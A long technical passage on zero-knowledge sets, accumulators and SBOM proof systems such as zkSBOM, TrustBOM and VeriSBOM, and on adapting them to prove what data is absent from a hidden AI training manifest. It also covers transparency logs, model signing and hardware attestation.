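Suppose a dishonest developer had two valid proofs for 010, one of inclusion and one of exclusion. Both start from the same published root, but one ends in a leaf with the non-zero value and the other in a leaf with 0, so they must diverge somewhere on the path down.

The two proofs may diverge because two different pairs of children have the same hash, which means the developer has found a collision in H. That should be infeasible. Otherwise, the developer has opened one commitment to two different values and can use the two openings to calculate b as a power of g. The inclusion proof also contains an e for which b = hᵉ. Combining the two expressions for b gives t, the exponent that nobody was supposed to be able to find. This is why only an inclusion proof has to reveal e.

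The argument fails if the developer chose h, because the developer would know t and could prove either presence or absence for any item. A hospital that relies on the scheme should check that the reference string came from a source the developer could not influence.

If two identifiers hashed to the same leaf and only one was in the manifest, an honest developer could not truthfully answer questions about both. Micali and colleagues solve this by choosing H so that any collision reveals t, which lets the developer open the leaf correctly for each question. A good hash function should never produce such a collision, but choosing H this way lets them prove that an honest developer can always answer.

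Even this soundness guarantee must depend on some problem being hard to solve. The published commitment is the same length whether the set has three entries or three million, so many different sets must fit the same commitment. The developer is bound to one of them only because it cannot compute the openings for the others. Any scheme that completely hides the set's size has this limitation.

### What zero knowledge promises

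Micali and colleagues define zero knowledge by comparing two games. In the real game, a curious verifier chooses any set and an honest developer commits to it. The verifier then asks any number of questions, and can choose each after seeing the previous proof. In the other game, a program called the simulator publishes a commitment while knowing nothing about the set. For each question, a trusted party tells the simulator the correct answer, and the simulator produces a matching proof.

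The scheme is zero-knowledge if the verifier cannot tell the real game from the simulated one. In the simulated game, the simulator creates the commitment without access to the set, and its proofs use no information about the set beyond the answers to the verifier's queries. If the real game looks the same to the verifier, the real commitment and proofs cannot reveal anything more than those answers.

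The simulator can do this because it also writes the reference string, so it knows t and can open every commitment in the tree to whatever value it needs. A real developer doesn't know t and can't open the commitments this way, which is how the scheme can be both zero-knowledge and sound.

The proofs also hide the size of the set, because each one has exactly k levels and every node beside the path is a pair of random-looking numbers. After ten inclusion proofs, the hospital knows that the manifest has at least ten entries, but it learns no upper limit on the number, "not even a ridiculously large" one. A verifier that chooses its questions well can still learn a good deal from the answers, and the definition does not prevent this.

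### Mercurial commitments and shorter proofs

The original description mixes the tree with the number theory, which makes it hard to see which parts are essential. *Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Chase, Healy and colleagues, 2009), the full version of a 2005 conference paper, separates the two. It defines a mercurial commitment as one that its maker can create as either hard or soft and can later open fully or "tease" (open partially). A hard commitment can be opened or teased to only one value, while a soft commitment can be teased to any value but never opened. A tease to a value m therefore guarantees that if the commitment can be opened at all, it opens to m.

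The developer proves inclusion with a chain of openings and exclusion with a chain of teases. Teases are enough to prove absence because, if X were in the set, every commitment on the path to it would be hard, and the developer could not tease any of them to a different value.

Any mercurial commitment can be combined with a collision-resistant hash function to build a zero-knowledge set. Chase and colleagues built one such commitment from the difficulty of factoring large numbers and others from more general assumptions. They also showed that every zero-knowledge set requires a collision-resistant hash function. A string of bits can be treated as a database that records the bit at each position, and the developer can commit to it with fixed randomness. A developer who found two strings with the same commitment could prove two different values for the same position, which a secure zero-knowledge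 set must prevent. The commitment is therefore a collision-resistant hash of the string. Catalano, Dodis and Visconti later showed that such a hash function is also sufficient in theory, without relying on discrete logarithms, but Chase and colleagues describe constructions of this general kind as impractical.

They also give a more detailed operation count for a version based on discrete logarithms. Checking a proof takes seven exponentiations per level of the tree, three for the commitment and four for the hash function. The 2003 bound of two per level is lower partly because it counts hashes separately, even though the hash function that Micali and colleagues suggest is itself computed using exponentiations.

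The proofs are long because they cover every level of the tree. Giving each node more branches would reduce the number of levels, but a proof normally has to include all the siblings at each level, and the extra siblings outweigh the saving. *Zero-Knowledge Sets with short proofs* (Catalano, Fiore and Messina, 2008) avoids this problem with a mercurial commitment to a whole sequence of values. A tease has the same length however long the sequence is, although full openings still grow with it. This makes exclusion proofs up to 73% shorter than in the best earlier version, and inclusion proofs up to 33% shorter.

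That suits a manifest, where most proofs are likely to be exclusion proofs. But the developer and the hospital have to accept the Strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which was still new in 2008 and is stronger than the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

### Accumulators

An accumulator also condenses a set into one short value. The best-known kind uses RSA arithmetic. The developer turns each entry into a prime number, multiplies the primes to get u, and publishes A = gᵘ mod N, where N is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. If item X is not in the set, its prime y does not divide u, so there are integers s and v for which su + vy = 1. The developer sends s and B = gᵛ, and the verifier checks that Aˢ × Bʸ = g mod N. The proof stays short no matter how many entries the set has.

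But it hides very little. The published value contains no randomness, so a competitor can test guesses against it, just as with an unsalted root. Each exclusion proof also leaks information about the whole set, because s reveals the remainder when u is divided by y. A verifier that collects about as many exclusion proofs as the set has entries can combine the remainders to recover u. It can then test any identifier by checking whether its prime divides u.

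Accumulators are still useful as a component of zero-knowledge sets. *Rotatable Zero Knowledge Sets* (Chen, Dodis and colleagues) uses an ordered accumulator, which records entries in order of arrival and supports exclusion proofs. This accumulator is based on a Merkle tree, and separate layers of cryptography hide its contents.

### Ordered zero-knowledge sets

Chen and colleagues were working on key transparency. Providers of encrypted messaging keep a directory of their users' public keys, and a dishonest provider could give someone the wrong key to read their messages. In a key-transparency system, the provider commits to the directory and proves each answer against that commitment. The directory may have billions of entries and changes constantly, so hundreds of exponentiations per entry would be too many. These systems use an ordered zero-knowledge set, which is related to the 2003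 construction but requires less computation and leaks some information.

The zero-knowledge set relies on a verifiable random function (VRF), a function f that only the holder of a secret key can compute and whose outputs look random to everyone else. The holder can prove that an output is correct without revealing the key. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the secret key is a number a, the public key is gᵃ, and f(x) = F(x)ᵃ, where F is a hash function.

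For a manifest, the developer would put each entry x at position f(x) in a Merkle tree. To prove X is absent, the developer reveals f(X), proves that this is the right position, and shows that it is empty. Competitors cannot test guesses offline because they cannot compute f. The developer cannot hide X at a different position because f gives only one output for each input. An ordinary salted hash would not work because it lacks this guarantee.

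According to Chen and colleagues, adding an entry takes one exponentiation and checking an answer takes four, compared with up to 512 for each in the 2003 construction. But the tree now contains only real entries, without fake branches to disguise its shape, and its paths are only as long as they need to be, so they reveal roughly how many entries there are.

Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Parakeet*, state the leakage of their own version openly. Every answer reveals the size of the set, and an inclusion proof also reveals when the developer added the item. Chen and colleagues write the leakage into their definition of security. Their simulator receives some extra information besides the answers, and the system may reveal that information and nothing more. They number each batch of additions as an epoch. For a manifest, their definition allows the following to leak:

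| Event | What may leak besides the answer |
|---|---|
| The developer adds entries | How many it added, and which of them the verifier had already asked about and found absent |
| The verifier asks about an item that is present | The epoch in which the developer added it |
| The verifier asks about an item that is absent | Nothing, unless it is asking about an earlier epoch and the developer has since added the item under the same key; then the epoch of that addition |
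| The developer adds entries and changes its secret key | Only how many it added |
| An attacker steals the developer's records | The whole set, and the names of later additions until the developer changes its key |

Suppose the hospital asks about X in January and receives an exclusion proof, which contains f(X). In March the developer adds three entries, including X. Anyone who checks the March update sees three new positions, and the hospital can recognise f(X) among them without asking again. The hospital would probably welcome that, but a competitor that had asked about a hundred datasets in January could also recognise any of them in the update.

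A developer that commits only once, when it releases a model, avoids most of this leakage because all the entries belong to the same epoch and only their number is revealed. The developer can hide the exact number by adding dummy entries.

The usual definition of soundness rules out contradictory proofs but does not guarantee that a dishonest developer knew its whole set when it committed. Chen and colleagues use a stronger definition, which requires that the full set could in principle be extracted from the commitment and the developer's hash computations. This matters if a developer might try to build its commitment from someone else's. Catalano and colleagues mention related work on independent zero-knowledge sets, which prevent one party from making its set depend on another's hidden set.

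### How long the guarantees last

A hospital may use a model for years, and a competitor could still be interested in the model's data sources long afterwards, so the cryptography has to remain secure well after the purchase. A sufficiently large quantum computer would make discrete logarithms and factoring easy, but it would only partly weaken good hash functions. The developer's risk therefore depends on which construction it chose.

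In the 2003 construction, the answers can be trusted only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. A dishonest developer who could compute them would find t and could then prove that any item was absent. Replacing H with a standard hash function such as SHA-256 would not help, since the commitments would still depend on t. The manifest would stay secret, because Pedersen commitments hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. If the developer generated its random values from a seed, secrecy would also depend on the pseudorandom generator, which can be built from hash functions.

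Ordered sets largely reverse this, because the hash function of the Merkle tree fixes which positions are filled, while the VRF hides what they stand for. *oZKS*, Microsoft's open-source library for ordered sets, supports two elliptic curves for its VRF, FourQ and NIST P-256, and both depend on a form of the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone who could solve it could get the secret key from the public one, compute f for any dataset name, and compare the result with the positions shown in old proofs and updates. Changing the key afterwards would not protect proofs that someone had already saved.

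An exclusion proof from the 2003 construction remains good evidence even after someone computes t, if the hospital can show that it received the proof before anyone could do so. But a later break can end an ordered set's secrecy, because a competitor can save the set's proofs today and attack them in ten years.

The question became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not name the algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

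A developer therefore cannot tell whether its own scheme is affected. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses do not extend to the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematical principles. Those standards mainly replace methods based on factoring and discrete logarithms, so it is reasonable to suspect a problem somewhere among those methods, but Anthropic's statement does not confirm one. This does not show that zero-knowledge sets are broken, but it would be a mistake to ignore the reported weaknesses when choosing a new scheme today.

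Switching to the new standards would not directly solve the problem either, because they cover key exchange and digital signatures, not VRFs or zero-knowledge sets. A more promising approach combines a sparse Merkle tree, whose root is salted, with a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof that also relies only on hashes. Both the truth of the answers and the secrecy of the manifest would then depend on hash functions.

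A developer that has already published a commitment would have to make a new one and prove that it contains the same manifest. Otherwise, it could remove flagged components from the list unnoticed. Chen and colleagues' method for changing the VRF key includes such a proof, but the old and new keys both depend on the same discrete logarithm problem. Moving to a hash-based scheme would require a different proof, which the developer would have to produce while the old commitment was still binding.

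## Choosing among the existing systems

Since 2025, four research groups have published systems for answering questions about a hidden SBOM. Sorger and colleagues built zkSBOM on a zero-knowledge set, and Nguyen and colleagues built TrustBOM on a sparse Merkle tree. *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) describes a system that checks every component against an auditor's records. Petra, from Abu Ishgair and colleagues, encrypts parts of the SBOM so that different readers can open different parts. All four are prototypes for ordinary software and assume that the developer's list is true.

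| System | What a customer can establish | Who else sees the whole list | Whom the customer has to trust | The work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkSBOM | Whether a named item is on the list | The operator | Whoever runs the public log | Items asked about |
| TrustBOM | That no item in a batch is on the list | Auditors of the build process | Those auditors | Items asked about |
| VeriSBOM | That every component on the list is approved | Nobody, if the developer makes its own proofs | The package registry and the auditor | Components on the list |
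| Petra | What the fields open to that customer contain | Readers with full access | The key service and those readers | Size of the SBOM |

### Proving that no component is flagged

In zkSBOM, a third party called the operator answers customers' questions. The developer uploads its SBOM to the operator, which commits to the listed components and returns the commitment with the random seed it used. The developer repeats the calculation with that seed to check that the operator committed to the right list. A customer then sends the operator the number of a published vulnerability. The operator looks up the affected packages in a public database and returns one proof for each. The customer also looks up the packages to check that the proofs cover the right ones.

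The developer has to trust the operator not to leak the list, but nobody has to trust the operator to answer truthfully, because it cannot make a false proof that matches the commitment. An AI developer that didn't want to show its data sources to another company could therefore run the operator's software itself, and the proofs would be just as hard to forge.

Sorger and colleagues tried the system on Kubernetes, the content-management system Strapi, the Python package manager uv and the database Apache Druid. For each project, the operator proved the presence of one component with a known vulnerability and the absence of every package affected by a different vulnerability. For Druid, it proved the presence of log4j-core 2.8.2, which is vulnerable to Log4Shell. All the proofs passed. The team knew the answers when it chose the test cases, so the tests show that the parts work together but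 don't measure how often identifiers match in practice.

On a laptop, the operator took 0.27 seconds to commit to 1,000 entries and 4 to 9 milliseconds to make a proof, which the customer could check in under half a millisecond. The team also committed to 43,940 real SBOMs of up to 1,000 components each and got nearly the same results as with artificial lists. It made no proofs for those SBOMs, because the dataset does not record which components are vulnerable.

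The prototype omits the signature, the transparency log and the developer's check of the commitment. Without them, a dishonest operator could commit to an altered list, and a developer could show different commitments to different customers. The prototype also uses Microsoft's oZKS library for ordered sets, so its proofs reveal the approximate number of entries.

In TrustBOM, the developer makes the proofs itself with RISC Zero, a zero-knowledge virtual machine that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The program takes the Merkle path for each flagged package as a private input and checks that each path leads from an empty leaf to the root. It outputs the root, a hash of the list of flagged packages, and a yes-or-no result. The customer checks that the proof comes from the right program, that the root matches the one on a public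 blockchain, and that the hash matches its own list.

A yes from TrustBOM means that every package in the batch is absent. Because the developer can also produce a no by feeding in a broken path, TrustBOM cannot prove that a component is present, but zkSBOM can.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it with the SBOM of a commercial application from the German company adesso and 200 vulnerable Java packages. On an Nvidia L4 graphics processor (GPU), which rents for about $0.70 an hour, a proof covering two packages took 2.4 seconds. A proof covering all 200 took 178.9 seconds and was 21.4 MB, or about 0.9 seconds and 0.1 MB per package. They estimate that covering every known vulnerable package in Java's Maven registry would take 92 minutes and cost $1.07, and covering all of npm's vulnerabilities would take 53 hours and cost $37.49. At zkSBOM's rate, 200 exclusion proofs would take less than 0.1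 seconds on a laptop and total about 0.5 MB.

TrustBOM takes roughly two thousand times the work but has two advantages. The customer never sees a Merkle path, so the path cannot reveal the size of the list, and the proofs depend on hash functions instead of discrete logarithms. However, TrustBOM publishes its root on the blockchain unsalted, so a competitor can test guesses about the list against it. Salting the root would add only one step to the program.

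The proofs also depend on the software behind them being correct. Nguyen and colleagues report a flaw in RISC Zero, CVE-2025-61588, in the function through which a program reads its inputs. The flaw let whoever ran the virtual machine execute their own code inside it and forge proofs of computations that were never carried out correctly. In TrustBOM, the developer runs the virtual machine, so a hospital could have received a forged exclusion proof for X and found nothing wrong with it, even though X was in the committed tree and SHA-256 remained secure.

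The flaw did not affect the commitment, which is an ordinary hash, so a developer can use repaired software to make new proofs from the same root. Customers should ask for these new proofs and reject any made with the faulty versions. VeriSBOM has a similar risk. Its proofs rely on a circuit, a set of equations that encodes the check, and Castiglione and colleagues warn that a missing equation could let a developer fake compliance. zkSBOM uses neither virtual machines nor circuits, but an error in its library could have the same effect.

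### Proving that every component is approved

A customer may prefer to ask whether someone has vetted every component. zkSBOM is poorly suited to this, as Sorger and colleagues acknowledge in a talk, because the developer would have to give an inclusion proof for each component, which would reveal the list. With a true zero-knowledge set, even those proofs would not be enough, because the set hides its size and the customer couldn't tell whether the developer had withheld proofs for some components.

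VeriSBOM uses two public Merkle trees. A package registry, such as Rust's crates.io, maintains the first, which has a leaf for each package. An auditor maintains the second, where the leaf in the same position holds 1 if the package complies with a policy and 0 if it does not. For each component, the developer proves in zero knowledge that the package is in the first tree and that its leaf in the second holds 1. A technique called folding combines these proofs one by one, so the customer receives a single short proof.

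A package passes only if everything it depends on passes too. Castiglione and colleagues define the compliance of a package p as

C(p) = L(p) × ∏ C(d),

where L(p) is 1 if p itself complies, and the product runs over its dependencies d. One 0 anywhere below p makes C(p) equal to 0.

On an ordinary laptop, the developer needed 4.1 seconds to generate a proof for 11 dependencies and 13.6 seconds for 60. At about 0.19 seconds for each additional component, the 313-entry manifest from the earlier example would take about a minute. The proof is always about 13 KB, and checking it takes 80 to 95 milliseconds. Registry size has little effect on proving time. For a program with 300 dependencies, going from 1,000 packages to a million added about four seconds, or less than 10%.

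Customers have to get both roots directly from the registry and the auditor, because a dishonest developer could build its own pair of trees in which everything passes. The layout of the trees also needs work. A package's position comes from a hash of its name, shortened to fit the tree. In a tree with 2²⁰ places, for example, about 61% of a million packages would share a place with another. A much deeper tree would solve this but make the proofs somewhat slower.

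VeriSBOM can handle at least some properties that change over time, such as whether a component has a known vulnerability, so Sorger and colleagues' objection that it does not is too strong. Two of the four scenarios that Castiglione and colleagues simulated involve such a change. In one, the auditor flags a component and publishes a new root, and the customer rejects the old proof. In the other, the developer replaces the component and makes a new proof that passes.

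The objection is fairer when applied to speed and effort. Each new root outdates every earlier proof, so all developers have to prove compliance again, including those that never used the flagged component. Until they do, a customer can't tell whether a supplier is affected or just slow to produce a new proof. On the morning of Log4Shell, the hospital would have had to wait for the auditor and then for the supplier. With zkSBOM, it could have asked as soon as someone published the affected package names, without needing a new commitment.

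The value of an approval also depends on how the auditor treats unexamined packages. In Castiglione and colleagues' system, the auditor picks out the non-compliant packages, which suggests that all the others start with a 1. If so, the second tree is another form of hazard list, with the added guarantee that every component comes from the registry. For a true approved list, the auditor has to start every package at 0 and change it only after examining it.

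### Showing parts of the list to chosen readers

In Petra, the developer attaches an access rule to each part of the SBOM. For example, a rule might let only auditors and federal agencies read version numbers. A trusted key service gives each reader a key that encodes their role, and the key opens only the parts whose rules allow that role.

Abu Ishgair and colleagues tested this on 3,380 SBOMs averaging 242 packages each. Encryption took less than a second for an average-sized SBOM and about two seconds at most. It increased storage by less than 13% on average, but by 51% for a medium-sized SBOM under one of the two test policies.

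Petra proves nothing about the contents of fields that a reader cannot open. A customer without permission to read package names cannot tell whether Log4j is among them, but can see the structure of the tree and therefore roughly how many components there are. If the developer removes a field that the customer has no key for, the customer cannot detect it, because the result looks the same as it would under a stricter access rule. A regulator with full access can read the list and see that a component is not on it. Petra therefore suits an arrangement in which customers trust a regulator to check the list.

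Gour and Bhatt propose a simpler scheme in which the developer opens individual entries of a salted Merkle tree for an auditor. Building the tree for 10,000 components takes 22 milliseconds and each opening is 481 bytes, but the scheme cannot prove that a component is absent. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs don't fit commercial build systems, citing 8 seconds per proof and a limit of 96 packages. These figures describe one kind of circuit, whereas zkSBOM has no circuit and the work needed for a TrustBOM proof doesn't depend on the number of packages in the SBOM. Their objection that a bare yes or no doesn't help a developer find out what went wrong is more convincing.

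### Packages, base models and data

The choice between a hazard list and an approved list matters most when the developer has used something that nobody has examined. An exclusion proof passes in that case, while a proof against a strict approved list fails. For example, the developer that trained on `dataset:medtext-tools/discharge-corpus@1` without knowing it was a copy of X could prove that X was absent from its manifest. A strict approved list would have required an auditor to examine the corpus before the developer could finish its proof, and the auditor might have recognised the notes.

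Both methods are practical for packages, and they complement each other. Registries already provide the names and dependencies that an auditor needs, so a customer could require a proof against an approved list at the time of purchase. But researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in packages that auditors have approved, so the customer also needs exclusion proofs that it can request the day a vulnerability is found.

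An approved list probably suits base models best. A manifest contains only a few of them, and many developers start from the same well-known families, so one auditor's work could serve many customers. VeriSBOM's rule for dependencies also applies to ancestry. If a regulator flags an early model, the auditor gives a 0 to that model and every descendant the auditor knows about. A strict auditor would have to refuse many models, since about 60% of those that Erfan and colleagues studied have no training data listed in the public record. Customers may consider that the right outcome, but developers would have fewer models to build on.

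A hazard list suits most training data. An auditor could approve well-known public datasets by name, but no registry covers data the way crates.io covers Rust packages, and a developer would have to show the auditor any private or licensed collection to get it approved. Nobody can vet a billion documents one by one, so the practical test for files and documents is whether any of them matches a flagged hash.

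### Costs at the scale of training data

Hashing individual documents makes both lists far longer than anything these systems have handled. The figures below extrapolate linearly from the published rates, which come from lists of up to 1,000 entries for zkSBOM and batches of up to 200 flagged items for TrustBOM. The first and third rows use the hospital example, with 12 datasets of 200,000 notes each.

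| Task | At zkSBOM's rate (one laptop) | At TrustBOM's rate (one L4 GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 2.4 million note hashes | 11 minutes | No published rate |
| Commit to a billion document hashes | 75 hours | No published rate |
| Exclude the 200,000 notes in X | 80 seconds, 0.5 GB of proofs | 50 hours, $35, 20 GB |
| Exclude a million flagged hashes | 400 seconds, 2.6 GB of proofs | 250 hours, $175, 100 GB |

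zkSBOM's method therefore looks practical for the hospital, even at the level of single notes. The figures for a billion documents are less certain. At the measured rate, zkSBOM's database would grow to more than 700 GB, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. The Merkle paths would be about three times as long as with 1,000 entries, so the proofs might be twice the size shown.

A single proof also took about 5 milliseconds longer with 1,000 entries than with an empty list. If the time kept growing linearly, each query against a billion entries would take well over an hour. Loading the list probably accounts for most of the extra time, since a thousand proofs made together took only 0.4 seconds. Keeping the tree loaded could avoid most of the delay.

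The developer can divide much of this work among machines. Most of the calculation for one entry in an ordered set doesn't depend on the other entries, so a hundred laptops could commit to a billion hashes in about 45 minutes. TrustBOM's batches are also independent, so 250 GPUs could finish a million exclusions in an hour for the same $175.

Recursion would reduce the size of TrustBOM's proofs. A recursive proof shows that other proofs are valid, so the developer could replace 100 GB of proofs with a single short one. Recursion would add computing time, because the developer would still have to make all the original proofs first. Nguyen and colleagues list it as future work, so that a customer could check several releases at once.

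A change to TrustBOM's checking program could save more time. For each flagged item, the program computes all 256 hashes from the leaf to the root. With 313 entries in the tree, it could usually skip the empty subtrees, whose hashes are already known, and compute about ten hashes instead. Because hashing takes up most of the computation, this might make the proofs more than ten times faster. The program would need to pad every path to the same length, or its running time would leak information about the manifest's size.

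When the hazard list is much longer than the manifest, the developer can also check each manifest entry against the hazard list, instead of checking each flagged component against the manifest. The verifier puts the million public flagged hashes into a sparse Merkle tree, and the developer proves that each of the manifest's 313 entries is absent from that tree. The developer also has to prove that those entries are the whole manifest by rebuilding the committed root from them, which takes about the same amount of hashing again. At TrustBOM's rate, the two steps together would take less than ten minutes instead of 250 hours.

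Reversing the question doesn't help if the manifest itself contains a billion document hashes. VeriSBOM's work grows with the size of the manifest, so it would need about six years on the laptop that Castiglione and colleagues used.

### Systems for AI models

No published system appears to prove that an item is absent from a hidden AI manifest. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the closest, a tool called Witnesses that is designed to show what data went into a training run. The tool hashes every sequence of a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) during training. A website checks the resulting record and stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports an item as present by mistake but never misses one it holds. If the filter reports that a passage is absent, the passage's hash was not in the record.

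Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The tool takes its list from the training run, whereas the four software systems rely on a list the developer supplies.

However, Witnesses does little to hide which public datasets a developer used. Anyone who can query the filter can test any text they can guess, and the website compares the hashes with known text collections and names any matches. Liu and Sharma claim full protection against both undeclared data and false claims of exclusion only when the verifier has the training data as well as the model. A developer with a secret data list could not give the hospital its training data.

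Other AI systems solve part of the problem. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) commits each training example to a Merkle tree together with its source and licence. The developer can then prove that training drew only on those examples and stayed within a quota for each category. The quotas are meant to balance classes or languages, but a quota of zero for a flagged source would let the developer prove that training used no examples labelled with that source.

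ZkAudit, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, is more general. The developer commits to its training data and weights, proves that the data produced the weights, and later proves the result of any calculation an auditor requests, such as a search for X.

Some tools address related problems. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes AICert, which uses a security chip to tie dataset hashes to a model's weights. This makes the record harder to fake but does not let anyone query it in secret. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) proves the result of a statistical test of whether a model was probably trained on a given text, without using a manifest or revealing the model.

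A developer who wants exclusion proofs for an AI manifest today would have to adapt one of the systems built for software. The cryptography would need little change, because zero-knowledge sets and sparse Merkle trees accept any string as an entry. The lookup step would be harder to replace, because zkSBOM uses GitHub's public database to turn a vulnerability's number into a list of affected packages, and datasets seem to have no established equivalent. Each verifier would have to compile its own list of a flagged dataset's names, mirrors and file hashes.

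## Publishing the commitment and answering queries

Before the hospital can rely on an exclusion proof, it has to know that the commitment belongs to the model it is buying and that other customers see the same one. Sorger and colleagues specify a release procedure for software that covers both points. Adapted to a model, it has seven steps:

1. The developer hashes the weights and the software it ships with them, and combines the results into one hash, w. It can't later answer from the manifest of a cleaner model, because that manifest belongs to a different hash.
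2. It commits to the manifest and gets the commitment c. If someone announces a hazard later, the developer can't drop the flagged entry and still make proofs that match c.
3. It signs c and w together, along with the product's name and version. After that it can't deny that the manifest is its own.
4. It enters the signed record in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can read and that only grows. The developer can't show one manifest to the regulator and another to customers, because everyone who looks up w finds the same c.
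5. The hospital hashes the files it received, looks up the result in the log, checks the signature and sends its question. If the developer shipped different weights from the ones it logged, the lookup fails.
6. The developer returns a proof for each identifier in the question.
7. The hospital checks each proof against c and against its own list of identifiers, so a proof about some other item doesn't pass.

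In the original procedure, the developer signs only c, and the log stores the hash of the software beside it. The developer could then claim that someone else had paired its commitment with the wrong product. Signing c and the hash together rules out that claim.

The log also records when the developer made the commitment. A developer that committed in January can't have tailored its manifest to a hazard first announced in March, although it may have left out data it already knew was questionable.

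### Transparency logs and split views

A transparency log is typically a Merkle tree that gains a leaf with each entry. Its operator regularly publishes a signed root and can prove that an entry is in the tree and that each new version of the tree extends the last one. But an operator that colludes with the developer could keep two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each tree would look consistent to the people who saw it.

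TrustBOM avoids such a split view by recording its roots on a public blockchain. Malvai and colleagues avoid it without a blockchain by having independent witnesses sign each new commitment, which users accept only if enough witnesses have signed. With 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest, a commitment needs 2f + 1 signatures. If there are four witnesses and one is dishonest, two conflicting commitments would need three signatures each, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two is honest and would refuse. Malvai and colleagues note that *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an earlier directory system, simply assumed that all users could obtain the same commitment.

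Sorger and colleagues suggest using the log to allow only one commitment per software hash. A developer can get around that rule by changing one unimportant byte in a weight file, which gives the file a new hash. The developer could then ship every customer a slightly different copy, each with its own log entry and manifest. But all those entries would be public, so if each one has to include the product's name and version, a regulator or a suspicious customer can search for two entries that share both.

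Publishing w can also reveal that the product is an unmodified copy of a public model, since anyone can hash the public copy and compare the result with w. A developer that wants to hide this can log a salted hash and give the salt to its customers.

### What model signing already covers

The closest practice in use today is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how it works. The publisher hashes each model file, or parts of very large files, and lists the hashes in a fixed format. It can also compute a single root hash that represents the whole model. It then signs the list and stores the signature separately from the model. A customer recomputes the hashes from its own copy and compares them with the signed list.

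Publishers can sign with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes. The publisher then signs the files, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor. There is no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. The customer has to know in advance which account should have signed, and the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes that identity and its login provider as inputs.

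According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google to build signing into Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

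Model signing therefore already provides most of the first, third and fourth steps. It doesn't include a commitment to a hidden manifest, but CoSAI notes that publishers can add fields to the signed statement, such as one for a model card. The commitment could go in such a field, and the existing signature would then tie it to the weights and show who made the claim about the manifest. According to CoSAI, if the claim is false, customers find out some other way and stop trusting the signer.

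### Converted copies, fine-tunes and updates

A signature on the original weights often doesn't cover the file that people run. Many users download a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, because none recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler and its floating-point settings.

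That result is due more to poor records than to the task being impossible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

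Conversion can also add an ingredient. Some converters run the model over sample text to find which weights need the most precision, and if that text came from X, the original model's manifest won't list it. A developer can avoid both problems by making the quantized copies itself, adding the sample text to the manifest, and logging the hash of every copy.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it requires a new hash, a new manifest and a new commitment. A developer that fine-tunes another company's model may not have access to that company's hidden manifest, but it can commit to its own additions and name the base model's log entry. The hospital then needs an exclusion proof for X from each company. For a merge, in which a developer combines the weights of several models, the hospital needs a proof from the maker of each parent model and one for anything the developer added. If a parent has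 no commitment, the merged model's manifest should contain the `unknown:training-data` entry.

Frequent updates add more administrative work than computation. At zkSBOM's rate, committing to the 313-entry manifest takes about a tenth of a second. But a proof from January covers only the version logged in January, so a hospital whose supplier updates the model every week needs new proofs every week. The contract could require the developer to send them with each release, before the hospital switches over. The developer also has to keep the secret random values for retired versions, or it won't be able to answer when the hospital asks in December about the model that drafted its letters in May.

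### Models available only through an interface

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The hospital then has no weights to hash. It can see that the log contains a commitment for version 3.2, but it can't confirm that version 3.2 is handling its requests.

The easiest remedy is for the developer to include a signed receipt with each answer, stating that it came from weights with hash w. The receipt gives the hospital evidence if an insider or a court later exposes a lie, though it doesn't prevent the developer from lying.

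Hardware attestation gives more. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what code ran. The check would go as follows:

1. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
2. Inside the TEE, the serving program hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the program, the hash of the weights, the hospital's random number and a key for the connection.
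4. The hospital checks the hardware maker's certificate, compares the weight hash with the log, and sends its requests over a connection that uses that key.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an old statement, and the key stops it from passing requests on to another machine. The hospital has to trust the hardware maker and have someone review the serving program. Model size is another obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that some models exceed a terabyte and that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow, and proposes hashing on the GPU.

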